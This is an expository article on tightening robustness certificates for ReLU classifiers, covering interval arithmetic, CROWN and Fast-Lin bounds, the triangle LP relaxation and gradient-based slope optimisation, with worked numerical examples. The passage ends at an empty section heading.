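# Tightening neural network robustness certificates by optimisation

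## What a robustness certificate guarantees and why its radius is too small

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as an image, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier predict a different class. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input.

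Failing to find adversarial examples is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that several defences looked successful until someone tried a new kind of attack. A certificate covers every input in a region, including those nobody thought to try. However, methods that finish in seconds usually certify a region much smaller than the one that is actually safe, and methods that locate the exact boundary can run for hours on a small network. Tightening a certificate means enlarging the proved region without changing the trained network, using less computation than an exact answer would need.

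### The network, the margin and the ball

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as "a stack of layers". Each layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$, giving $\sigma(Wx+b)$. The last layer usually has no activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutions are also linear, so they fit the same description. All the difficulty of certification comes from $\sigma$, because without activations the network would be a single linear function and could be certified with simple arithmetic.

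Suppose the network predicts class $c$ on the input $x_0$. The margin against a rival class $j$ is $m_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, the difference between the two scores. The prediction holds throughout a region $B$ exactly when

$$\min_{x \in B} m_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every rival } j.$$

Verification is therefore a minimisation problem in which, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, stress, only the sign of the minimum matters. Nobody needs its exact value. Any proved lower bound on the margin will do, provided it is above zero. (The certificate concerns a constant prediction. If the network is wrong about $x_0$ to begin with, a proof that it stays wrong is of little use.)

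The usual region is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, which contains all $x$ with $\|x-x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. For example, a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set of 28-by-28 grey images, has 784 pixels, each scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

- In the $\ell_\infty$ norm only the largest change to any single pixel matters. A radius of 0.1 lets every pixel move by a tenth of the brightness range at once, like faint grain over the whole picture.
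- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes. A radius of 1 pays for turning one black pixel white, or for shifting ten pixels by 0.1 each.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. A radius of 1 also pays for one flipped pixel, but it stretches to a shift of 0.1 in a hundred pixels, or of about 0.036 in all 784.

Radii in different norms are not comparable. For a 784-dimensional input, a perturbation inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.8 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 78.4.

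### Three radii in a fixed order

For one input and one norm, three numbers matter. The minimum adversarial distortion $r_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that really changes the prediction. The certified radius $r_{\text{cert}}$ is the largest size for which a method has proved that no perturbation can do so. The attack radius $r_{\text{att}}$ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that some search has found. They always satisfy

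$$r_{\text{cert}} \le r_{\min} \le r_{\text{att}}.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because an attack produces an actual adversarial example, and the nearest one cannot be further away than that one. The left-hand inequality holds because a ball of radius greater than $r_{\min}$ contains an adversarial example, so no correct proof can certify it.

To find $r_{\text{cert}}$, a program typically runs a binary search: it bounds the margin over a ball, then enlarges the ball if the bound is positive and shrinks it otherwise. Suppose the search ends at 0.02 and the best attack succeeds at 0.06. The true value, $r_{\min}$, could lie anywhere between them. Better attacks lower the upper number, and tightening raises the lower one. Either number may be further from $r_{\min}$, but there is some evidence that it is often the lower one. On small networks where an exact solver could compute $r_{\min}$,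 Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, found that the radii from their fast certificates were two to three times smaller.

### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

A method is sound if it never certifies a region that contains a misclassified input. An unsound method guarantees nothing, so any tightening must preserve soundness. A method is complete, or exact, if, given enough time, it always either proves a region safe or finds an adversarial example. A sound but incomplete method may return "unknown" for a region that is in fact safe. Fast certification methods are sound but incomplete, and their radii are too small because they return "unknown" for larger regions that are also safe.

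Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves in practice like an incomplete one, except that the user can get more answers by raising the limit.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are ones for which nobody has an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every instance, and an algorithm for one would give an algorithm for all. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds, where a clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with values $q_1, q_2, q_3$, one ReLU computes

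$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 0 if all three are false and exactly 1 if at least one is true. A negated variable enters as $1-x$. Summing $y$ over $n$ clauses gives $n$ exactly when every clause holds, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches $n$ has solved the formula.

The inputs of a real network are continuous, so they need a constraint that rules out values such as $1/2$. Katz and colleagues add the term $\max(0,\epsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\epsilon)$, with a small $\epsilon$, and require it to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. As printed, this constraint does not work, because the term is 0 at $x=1/2$ and so that value is allowed. Requiring the term to equal $\epsilon$ fixes this, because it takes that value only at $x=0$ and $x=1$.

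Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complement of deciding whether one does, and a later paper, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), shows that several versions of this problem are co-NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The hardness also does not depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and bias and proved, under a standard assumption, that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all the resulting networks.

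Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an $\ell_1$ radius within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the minimum distortion for every network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2.

These statements all concern the worst case. Soltanalian says that his theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and Tjeng and colleagues verified some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs exactly. So the theory rules out a fast method that is always tight, but leaves open how tight a fast method can be on the networks people train.

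Exact verifiers mostly rely on branch and bound. The program computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the region is safe. If the program finds an input with a negative margin, the region is unsafe. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each separately. Typically it picks one ReLU and assumes that its input is non-negative in the first case and non-positive in the second, which makes that ReLU linear in each case. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with output $y = -\max(0,s) - \max(0,-s)$, where $s = x_1+x_2$ and both inputs lie in $[-2,2]$. The task is to prove $y > -5$. Since $s$ lies in $[-4,4]$, each ReLU outputs at most 4, and adding the two extremes gives only $y \ge -8$, which is too weak. Splitting on the sign of $s$ gives a tighter bound. If $s \ge 0$, the second ReLU outputs zero and $y = -s \ge -4$. The other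 case is symmetric, so one split is enough to prove $y > -5$.

An exact verifier can face $2^n$ cases for a network with $n$ ReLUs, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. A good choice of splits avoids nearly all of them on many problems, but Weng and colleagues cite a few hours for Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, to handle one input to a network of that size. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this leading verifier now processes tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. That is a large gain, though 32,768 simultaneous cases correspond to only fifteen successive splits if no case closes early. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still aims to compare verifiers' scalability and speed. A tighter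 bound at the start also helps the exact verifier, since it closes cases before they need splitting.

### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and lost radius

A ReLU needs a split only if its input can be both positive and negative within the ball. For example, suppose a neuron's input is $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$, which equals $0.2$ at the point $x_0 = (0.5, 0.3)$. If each coordinate can move by 0.1, then $z$ can move by $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$ in either direction. The neuron's pre-activation interval, the proved lower and upper limits $(l,u)$ on its input over the ball, is therefore $[-0.3,\, 0.7]$. Because this interval contains both signs, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it outputs $z$ for some points in the ball and zero for others.

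If the perturbation is reduced to 0.02, the interval becomes $[0.1,\, 0.3]$. The neuron is then stably active, and the ReLU can be replaced by $z$ with no error. With the original perturbation but a bias of $-0.7$ instead of $0.1$, the interval would be $[-1.1,\, -0.1]$ and the neuron would be stably inactive, with output zero throughout. Only unstable neurons introduce error, and their number tends to grow with the radius. This is one reason certificates that work well for tiny perturbations fail for larger ones.

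For an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, $z$ moves by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $w$ holds the neuron's weights and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For the same neuron and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $z$ moves by at most 0.5 in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, about 0.36 in the $\ell_2$ ball and 0.3 in the $\ell_1$ ball.

An incomplete method relaxes unstable neurons because splitting them all would take too much computation. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a simpler set that contains it, such as the region under a straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. This is the first source of looseness, because the bound must allow for outputs the neuron never produces. For the interval $[-0.3,\, 0.7]$, the line passes through 0.21 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures this relaxation error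 as the area between the bounding lines and the ReLU. Splitting the neuron removes the error.

The second source is the intervals. The calculation above was exact because the neuron is in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. In deeper layers, $l$ and $u$ come from bounds on earlier layers, which are already too wide. The toy network shows the crudest form of this problem. The limit of 4 on each ReLU was correct, but the two can never reach it together, so treating them separately gave a lower bound of $-8$ when the true minimum was $-4$.

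These two errors compound. Suppose loose bounds double the width of the neuron's interval around the same centre, to $[-0.8,\, 1.2]$. The line now passes through 0.48 at $z=0$, and the area of the triangle between the line and the ReLU grows from 0.105 to 0.48. A wider interval in one layer loosens the relaxation there, which widens the intervals in the next layer and can make stable neurons appear unstable.

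Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the intervals matter, although for an exact verifier. They tested the same MNIST classifier against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.1 twice, once with intervals computed over the ball and once with wider intervals computed over all valid images. The wider intervals increased the average number of search nodes per input from about 2 to about 650, and the total time from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

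### Two ways to score a method

Papers mainly measure progress by the average certified radius over a set of test inputs and by verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method certifies at one fixed perturbation size. Verified accuracy is a lower bound on the share that is truly robust, just as each certified radius is a lower bound on a minimum distortion. A complete verifier can close the gap. For one MNIST classifier at $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and certified the rest.

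The two measures can show different gains from the same improvement. Suppose three correctly classified inputs have certified radii of 0.080, 0.095 and 0.120, and a new method enlarges each by 6%. The average radius also rises by 6%. Verified accuracy at size 0.1 doubles from one in three inputs to two in three, because the middle radius rises above 0.1, but verified accuracy at size 0.11 does not change.

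The average certified radius can also mislead, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* for classifiers that take a majority vote under random noise. With 50 noise samples per input on a balanced two-class problem, a classifier that always predicts the same class has an average certified radius of 0.565, while one that gets every input right in 90% of noisy trials has an average of 0.544. The constant classifier scores higher because its radii are large on the half of the data it gets right.

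This objection is weaker when two methods certify the same trained network on the same inputs, because no valid radius can exceed that network's minimum distortion and a trivial classifier can't inflate either method's score. Inputs with large radii still dominate the average. Comparing averages across different networks is unreliable with any method.

Large certificates can also be obtained by training the network for them. Robust training changes the weights to reduce an estimate of the worst-case loss over a ball, which produces a different classifier, possibly with different accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tightening the certificate of a finished network improves only the proof and leaves the weights unchanged. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that exact verification is fast on networks trained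 with a relaxed bound as that estimate and much slower on normally trained ones. A large radius or a short running time may therefore owe more to the training than to the verifier, and only a comparison on identical weights can separate the two effects.

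## Computing a first certificate with linear bounds

The fastest methods prove a lower bound on the margin using matrix products, sign checks and a norm, without an optimisation solver. Every tightening method starts from these bounds.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method pushes a box through the network. For each neuron, the program stores a lower and an upper limit and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules. For a linear layer $z = Wh + b$, let $\mu$ hold the midpoints of the incoming intervals and $r$ their half-widths. The outgoing intervals have

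$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Some of the looseness is easy to avoid. Suppose the last layer computes the scores $3h$ and $2h$ for two classes, and $h$ lies in $[0,1]$. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of $0 - 2 = -2$ on the margin, but the margin is $3h - 2h = h$, which is never negative. Gowal and colleagues therefore include the subtraction in the last layer, and Weng and colleagues do the same for linear bounds by replacing the last weight matrix with the difference of two of its rows. From here on, the network has a single output, the margin against one rival class.

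The same kind of loss happens at every hidden layer, because a list of intervals does not record which neurons depend on the same inputs, and no such trick is available there. Gowal and colleagues found that training can make a network's interval bounds tight, but on an arbitrary, already trained network they are often very loose.

### Carrying a linear bound backwards

Bound propagation keeps the dependence on shared inputs. The program writes the margin as a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer, then rewrites it in terms of each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, works this way. So do CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and DeepPoly, which comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks sets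 of possible values.

Let $h^{(k)}$ be the outputs of hidden layer $k$, with $h^{(0)} = x$, and let $z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ be its pre-activations. With $K$ hidden layers, the margin is $v \cdot h^{(K)} + d$ for some coefficients $v$ and constant $d$.

An unstable ReLU with pre-activation interval $(l,u)$ lies between two bounding lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,z - \frac{ul}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

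The upper line joins $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, and its intercept is positive because $l$ is negative. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no relaxation.

The sign of a coefficient decides which line to use. The goal is a lower bound on a sum. If $v_i$ is positive, the sum is smallest when $h_i$ is small, so the program replaces $h_i$ with its lower line. If $v_i$ is negative, the sum is smallest when $h_i$ is large, so the upper line goes in. (For an upper bound on the output, the choices are reversed.) Let $s_i$ be the slope of the chosen line and $t_i$ its intercept. Substituting $z^{(K)} = W^{(K)}h^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}$, which is exact, turns the coefficients and the constant into

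$$v' = (v \odot s)\,W^{(K)}, \qquad d' = d + v \cdot t + (v \odot s)\cdot b^{(K)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The new expression has the same form as the old one, but one layer earlier, so the program repeats the step until it reaches the inputs. The result is a single linear function that satisfies $m(x) \ge a\cdot x + b$ for every $x$ in the ball.

Minimising that function over the ball takes one line. Write $x = x_0 + \epsilon y$ with $\|y\|_p \le 1$. The largest value of $a \cdot y$ over the unit $\ell_p$ ball is, by definition, the dual norm $\|a\|_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The smallest is its negative, so

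$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} m(x) \;\ge\; a\cdot x_0 - \epsilon\|a\|_q + b.$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the ball is certified against that rival. The program sums the absolute values of the coefficients for an $\ell_\infty$ ball, takes their Euclidean norm for an $\ell_2$ ball, and uses the largest absolute value for an $\ell_1$ ball.

Linear bounds are tighter than intervals on the toy network from the previous section. Its output is $y = -\max(0,s) - \max(0,-s)$ with $s$ in $[-4,4]$, and intervals gave $y \ge -8$. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so the bound uses their upper lines, $0.5s + 2$ and $-0.5s + 2$. The $s$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $y \ge -4$, which is the exact minimum. This proves $y > -5$ without the split that branch and bound used.

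DeepPoly stores its bounds a little differently. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), each neuron has two numerical bounds and two linear expressions in earlier neurons, one bounding it from below and one from above. Back-substitution then replaces each neuron with one of its expressions, chosen by the sign of the neuron's coefficient, as above. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats CROWN and DeepPoly as the same analysis.

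### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line can't be improved, because no straight line below it stays above the ReLU at both ends of the interval. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be varied, and Fast-Lin and CROWN differ in how they set it.

Fast-Lin takes $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the two lines parallel. The upper and lower bounds on the output then have the same coefficients, so one set of matrix products is enough to compute both. Weng and colleagues say they chose this value for convenience.

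CROWN picks the line that leaves the least area between itself and the ReLU. To the left of zero the gap is a triangle of area $\alpha l^2/2$, and to the right it is one of area $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$. The total,

$$\tfrac12\left(\alpha l^2 + (1-\alpha)u^2\right),$$

is linear in $\alpha$, so an endpoint always minimises it. CROWN therefore sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give the same area rule for DeepPoly.

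The rule helps noticeably on large networks. Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and CROWN on the same pretrained ReLU networks and the same 100 test images. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius rose by 21%, from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. These radii are still tiny. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.00169 is less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image.

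### Why the hidden layers come first

Every bounding line depends on its neuron's limits $l$ and $u$, so the program must compute these for all the hidden neurons before it can bound the margin. The dual norm gives the exact limits for the first hidden layer. For the second layer, the program treats each neuron as the network's output and carries a lower and an upper bound back through the first layer. The resulting limits determine the second layer's lines, which are needed to bound the third layer, and the program continues layer by layer to the output.

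Most of the computation goes into passing the bounds for each layer back through all the layers before it. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues therefore put the total number of operations on the order of $m^2n^3$.

Loose bounds weaken every later step, but they can still be useful as a first pass if they are quick to compute. Luna, the program that LeCates and Wu built, starts with interval arithmetic and skips the backward pass for any layer whose neurons the intervals already show to be stable. It also offers CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation because it uses interval bounds for all the hidden layers and runs a single backward pass from the output.

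### A worked example

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, print a network small enough to bound by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, one output and no biases. Numbering the hidden neurons from 1 to 4, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z_1 &= 2x_1 + x_2, & z_2 &= -3x_1 + 4x_2,\\
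z_3 &= 4h_1 - 2h_2, & z_4 &= 2h_1 + h_2,\\
f &= -2h_3 + h_4,
\end{aligned}$$

with $h_i = \max(0,z_i)$. The centre is $x_0 = (0,1)$ and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 2, so $x_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,3]$.

We first compute interval bounds. The first layer has $z_1 \in [-5,7]$ and $z_2 \in [-10,18]$, so $h_1 \in [0,7]$ and $h_2 \in [0,18]$. These give $z_3 \in [-36,28]$ and $z_4 \in [0,32]$. Neuron 4 is stable and the other three are unstable. The output range is $[-56,32]$.

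For the lower bound, the program starts at the output and works back. Neuron 3 has the coefficient $-2$, so it takes its upper line, with slope $28/64 = 0.4375$ and intercept $15.75$. Neuron 4 passes through unchanged:

$$\begin{aligned}
f &\ge -2(0.4375\,z_3 + 15.75) + z_4\\
&= -0.875\,z_3 + z_4 - 31.5\\
&= -1.5\,h_1 + 2.75\,h_2 - 31.5.
\end{aligned}$$

Now $h_1$ has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line, with slope $7/12$ and intercept $35/12$. The coefficient of $h_2$ is positive, so it takes its lower line, $\alpha z_2$. Marzari and colleagues set every $\alpha$ to 0 for simplicity, which removes $h_2$ altogether:

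$$\begin{aligned}
f &\ge -1.5\left(\tfrac{7}{12}z_1 + \tfrac{35}{12}\right) - 31.5\\
&= -1.75\,x_1 - 0.875\,x_2 - 35.875.
\end{aligned}$$

At the centre this function equals $-36.75$. The absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2.625, so moving by up to 2 in each coordinate can lower it by at most 5.25, which gives a bound of $-42$.

The upper bound goes the same way with the choices reversed. Neuron 3 takes its lower line, which is zero, so $f \le z_4 = 2h_1 + h_2$. Both remaining coefficients are positive and take upper lines, which gives

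$$f \le 0.405\,x_1 + 3.738\,x_2 + 12.262.$$

This equals 16.00 at the centre and can rise by 8.29, so $f \le 24.29$.

Marzari and colleagues also found the exact range, $[-33, 18.86]$, with a mixed-integer solver. (They print 18.89, but the maximum is $132/7$, at $x_1 = 6/7$ and $x_2 = 3$.) Since $f$ is negative at some points in this region, no sound method could certify the region. The example only shows how far each bound is from the exact range.

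It also shows that the area rule can backfire. Neuron 2 has the interval $[-10,18]$, so CROWN's own rule would set $\alpha = 1$, leaving an area of 50 instead of 162. The last line of the calculation then becomes

$$f \ge -10\,x_1 + 10.125\,x_2 - 35.875,$$

whose minimum over the region is $-66$. That is worse than the $-56$ from plain intervals. The minimum lies at the corner $(2,-1)$, where $z_2 = -10$. There the true output of neuron 2 is 0 and the lower line gives $-10$, an error that the coefficient 2.75 turns into 27.5. Area measures the gap over the whole interval, while the certificate depends on the gap at the worst input.

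The table below lists the bounds, all computed with the interval limits for the second layer. The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on $f$.

| Method | Lower | Upper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval arithmetic | −56.0 | 32.0 |
| Backward pass, Fast-Lin slopes | −56.2 | 50.4 |
| Backward pass, CROWN's area rule | −66.0 | 24.3 |
| Backward pass, every $\alpha = 0$ | −42.0 | 24.3 |
| Linear program with triangles | −40.7 | 23.9 |
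| Exact range | −33.0 | 18.9 |

Computing the second-layer limits with CROWN's rule as well weakens the lower bound on $f$ to $-78$. The backward passes give $[-40, 38.7]$ for neuron 3 and $[-8, 24.3]$ for neuron 4, so neuron 4 now looks unstable. All these bounds are valid, so a program can keep the tighter limit at every neuron, whichever method produced it. A more thorough remedy is to optimise $\alpha$.

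### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

A backward pass commits to one lower line per neuron. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, keeps both extreme ones. He describes an unstable ReLU by three constraints,

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},$$

which enclose a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. This is the tightest convex region around one ReLU over its interval. The third constraint is the upper line from before, and every lower line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 follows from the other two.

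The constraints for all unstable neurons, the exact equations of the linear layers and the limits on the input together form a linear program (LP). Its variables are the inputs and all the hidden values, and it minimises the margin. The network's true values satisfy every constraint, so the LP's minimum is a sound lower bound on the margin. The problem is strictly linear only for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls, as Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) note in *Fastened CROWN*. An $\ell_2$ ball has a curved boundary, so it needs a more general convex solver.

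In the worked example, the LP reaches its minimum of $-40.69$ at the input $(2, 1.5)$, where $z_2$ is zero. Decreasing $x_2$ from there raises the objective through $h_1$, and increasing it raises the objective through $h_2$, because the LP enforces both $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge z_2$. The remaining gap to $-33$ comes from the triangles, and no choice of $\alpha$ can close it while the limits stay the same.

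The LP's advantage comes entirely from the extra lower constraint. Lyu and colleagues proved that if each neuron has exactly one lower and one upper line, and all the calculations share the same lines, the LP and the backward pass give the same answer, so a solver is unnecessary.

The LP can also tighten the limits it depends on. Ehlers computes the initial limits by interval arithmetic, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value under the LP's constraints and rebuilds the triangles with the tighter limits, repeating this step if desired. Each round requires solving two LPs per neuron.

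Weng and colleagues measured how much the certified radius could be increased on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, which are small enough for the Reluplex solver to find the true minimum distortion in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With two layers, the average certified radius was 0.0309 for Fast-Lin and 0.0319 for the version that solves LPs at every neuron, while the average minimum distortion was 0.0777. With three layers, the figures were 0.0229, 0.0246 and 0.0682. The LP version therefore closed only about 2% and 4% of the gap, with far more computation. It helped much more for $\ell_2$ balls, raising the average radius from 0.628 to 0.918 with two layers and from 0.465 to 0.710 with three. These are very small networks, but the results suggest that the benefit of a better relaxation depends heavily on the type of perturbation.

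### Searching for the radius

This procedure returns "certified" or "unknown" for one value of $\epsilon$. The largest $\epsilon$ it certifies has no simple formula, since $\epsilon$ also affects the limits and, through them, the lines and the coefficients. Weng et al. and Zhang et al. therefore find it by binary search. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii found for each.

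We can reuse the network from the worked example by treating its output as a margin, which equals 6 at the centre. With CROWN's area rule and backward passes for the pre-activation limits, a search between 0 and 0.4 accepts radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.325, rejects 0.35, and converges to about 0.340. The minimum adversarial distortion is $14/41$, or about 0.3415, so tighter bounds could increase the certified radius by almost nothing. Interval arithmetic certifies only up to $14/65$, about 0.215. The area rule gave a worse bound than interval arithmetic at radius 2, but it does very well here because few neurons add much relaxation error. At radius 0.34, neurons 2 and 4 are stable, and neuron 1 is only just unstable, with the interval $[-0.02, 2.02]$.

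Each accepted radius is valid by itself, because the program recomputes every limit and line for that ball and the proof uses nothing from earlier steps of the search. The program can stop the search at any time and report the largest radius it has accepted. A rejection does not show whether the network is robust at that radius.

Binary search does assume that if one radius fails, all larger ones fail too. Interval arithmetic has this property, since a larger ball can only widen the intervals. The backward pass with CROWN's rule does not, because a change in $\epsilon$ can switch a lower slope from 0 to 1. Consider a network with one input, centre $x_0 = -1$ and margin

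$$m(x) = \max(0,\,h-1) - 0.9h + 1.5, \qquad h = \max(0,x).$$

The true margin is never below 0.6, so every radius is safe. For $\epsilon$ between 2 and 3, the second ReLU has the interval $[-1,\, \epsilon-2]$. The negative side is longer, so CROWN sets the lower slope to 0. The bound is then $2.4 - 0.9\epsilon$, which is positive only for $\epsilon$ below about 2.67. At $\epsilon = 3$ the two sides become equal and CROWN sets the slope to 1. The margin is then at least $(h-1) - 0.9h + 1.5 = 0.1h + 0.5$, so the bound is 0.5 for this and every larger radius.

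A binary search on the range from 0 to 5.6 would test 2.8 first, fail, and end near 2.67. Testing 3 instead would have succeeded, and that certificate would have covered all the balls with radii between 2.67 and 3 that the method could not certify directly.

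## Optimising the bounding lines in ReLU networks

Fast-Lin and CROWN set each lower slope from the neuron's own interval, regardless of how that slope affects the margin. Lyu and colleagues' method, FROWN (Fastened CROWN), instead treats the bounding lines as variables and searches for the ones that give the tightest final bound.

The search is safe because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. A poor choice weakens the certificate but can't make it wrong, and the program can stop at any time. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ of the final linear function now depend on the slopes, and the task is to make the resulting bound on the margin as large as possible:

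$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} g(\alpha), \qquad g(\alpha) = a(\alpha)\cdot x_0 - \epsilon\|a(\alpha)\|_q + b(\alpha).$$

The usual method is projected gradient ascent. At each step, the program computes the derivative of $g$ with respect to every slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises $g$, and resets any slope outside $[0, 1]$ to the nearer endpoint.

### Two slopes and a fivefold radius

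Consider the margin

$$f(x) = 1 + \max(0,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,x_1-x_2) - x_1 + \tfrac14 x_3$$

around the origin, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. A ReLU network can carry the linear terms through neurons that are always active. For example, $\max(0,x_1+10)-10$ equals $x_1$ for any radius up to 10. The other two ReLUs are unstable for every positive radius, and both have positive coefficients, so the program replaces them with their lower lines:

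$$f(x) \ge 1 + (\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,x_2 + \tfrac14 x_3.$$

Minimising this over the ball gives

$$g(\alpha) = 1 - \epsilon\left(|\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1| + |\alpha_1-\alpha_2| + \tfrac14\right).$$

With slopes $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, the bracket is 1.25 and the bound stays positive up to a radius of 0.8. Changing the slopes to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ reduces the bracket to 0.25 and increases the radius to 4. No method could certify a larger radius, because the margin reaches zero at $(0,0,-4)$ and turns negative just beyond that point.

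Both unstable neurons have the interval $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$. CROWN's area rule gives them a slope of 1 and certifies 0.8. Fast-Lin's rule, $u/(u-l)$, gives $\tfrac12$ and certifies 4, but only because of the symmetry. If the term $-x_1$ becomes $-2x_1$, the intervals stay the same but the best slopes become $(1,1)$, so CROWN certifies 4 and Fast-Lin 0.8. A rule that depends only on the interval assigns the same slopes in both networks, so it can't give the best slopes for both.

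The gradient contains the missing information. Take $\epsilon = 1$ in the original network and start from CROWN's slopes, $(1,1)$. The linear function is $1 + x_1 + \tfrac14x_3$, which is lowest at $x_1 = x_3 = -1$, where it equals $-0.25$. It doesn't depend on $x_2$, so take $x_2 = 0$. The derivative of $g$ with respect to a slope is the neuron's coefficient times its input at this worst point. Both neurons have an input of $-1$, so gradient ascent lowers both slopes. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives slopes of $(0.9, 0.9)$ and a bound of $-0.05$. The second gives $(0.8, 0.8)$ and a bound of 0.15, which certifies the ball. Three more steps would bring both slopes to $\tfrac12$ and the bound to 0.75.

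In general, the gradient lowers a slope if the neuron's input is negative at the worst point and raises it if the input is positive.

Optimisation can fail in two ways even on this small problem. With a step size of 1, the slopes jump from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ and back indefinitely, so programs shrink the step over time and keep the best bound found so far. The slopes also have to move together from $(1,1)$, because changing one at a time doesn't help. If $\alpha_2$ stays at 1, the bracket is 1.25 for every value of $\alpha_1$.

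### Separate lines for each bounded neuron

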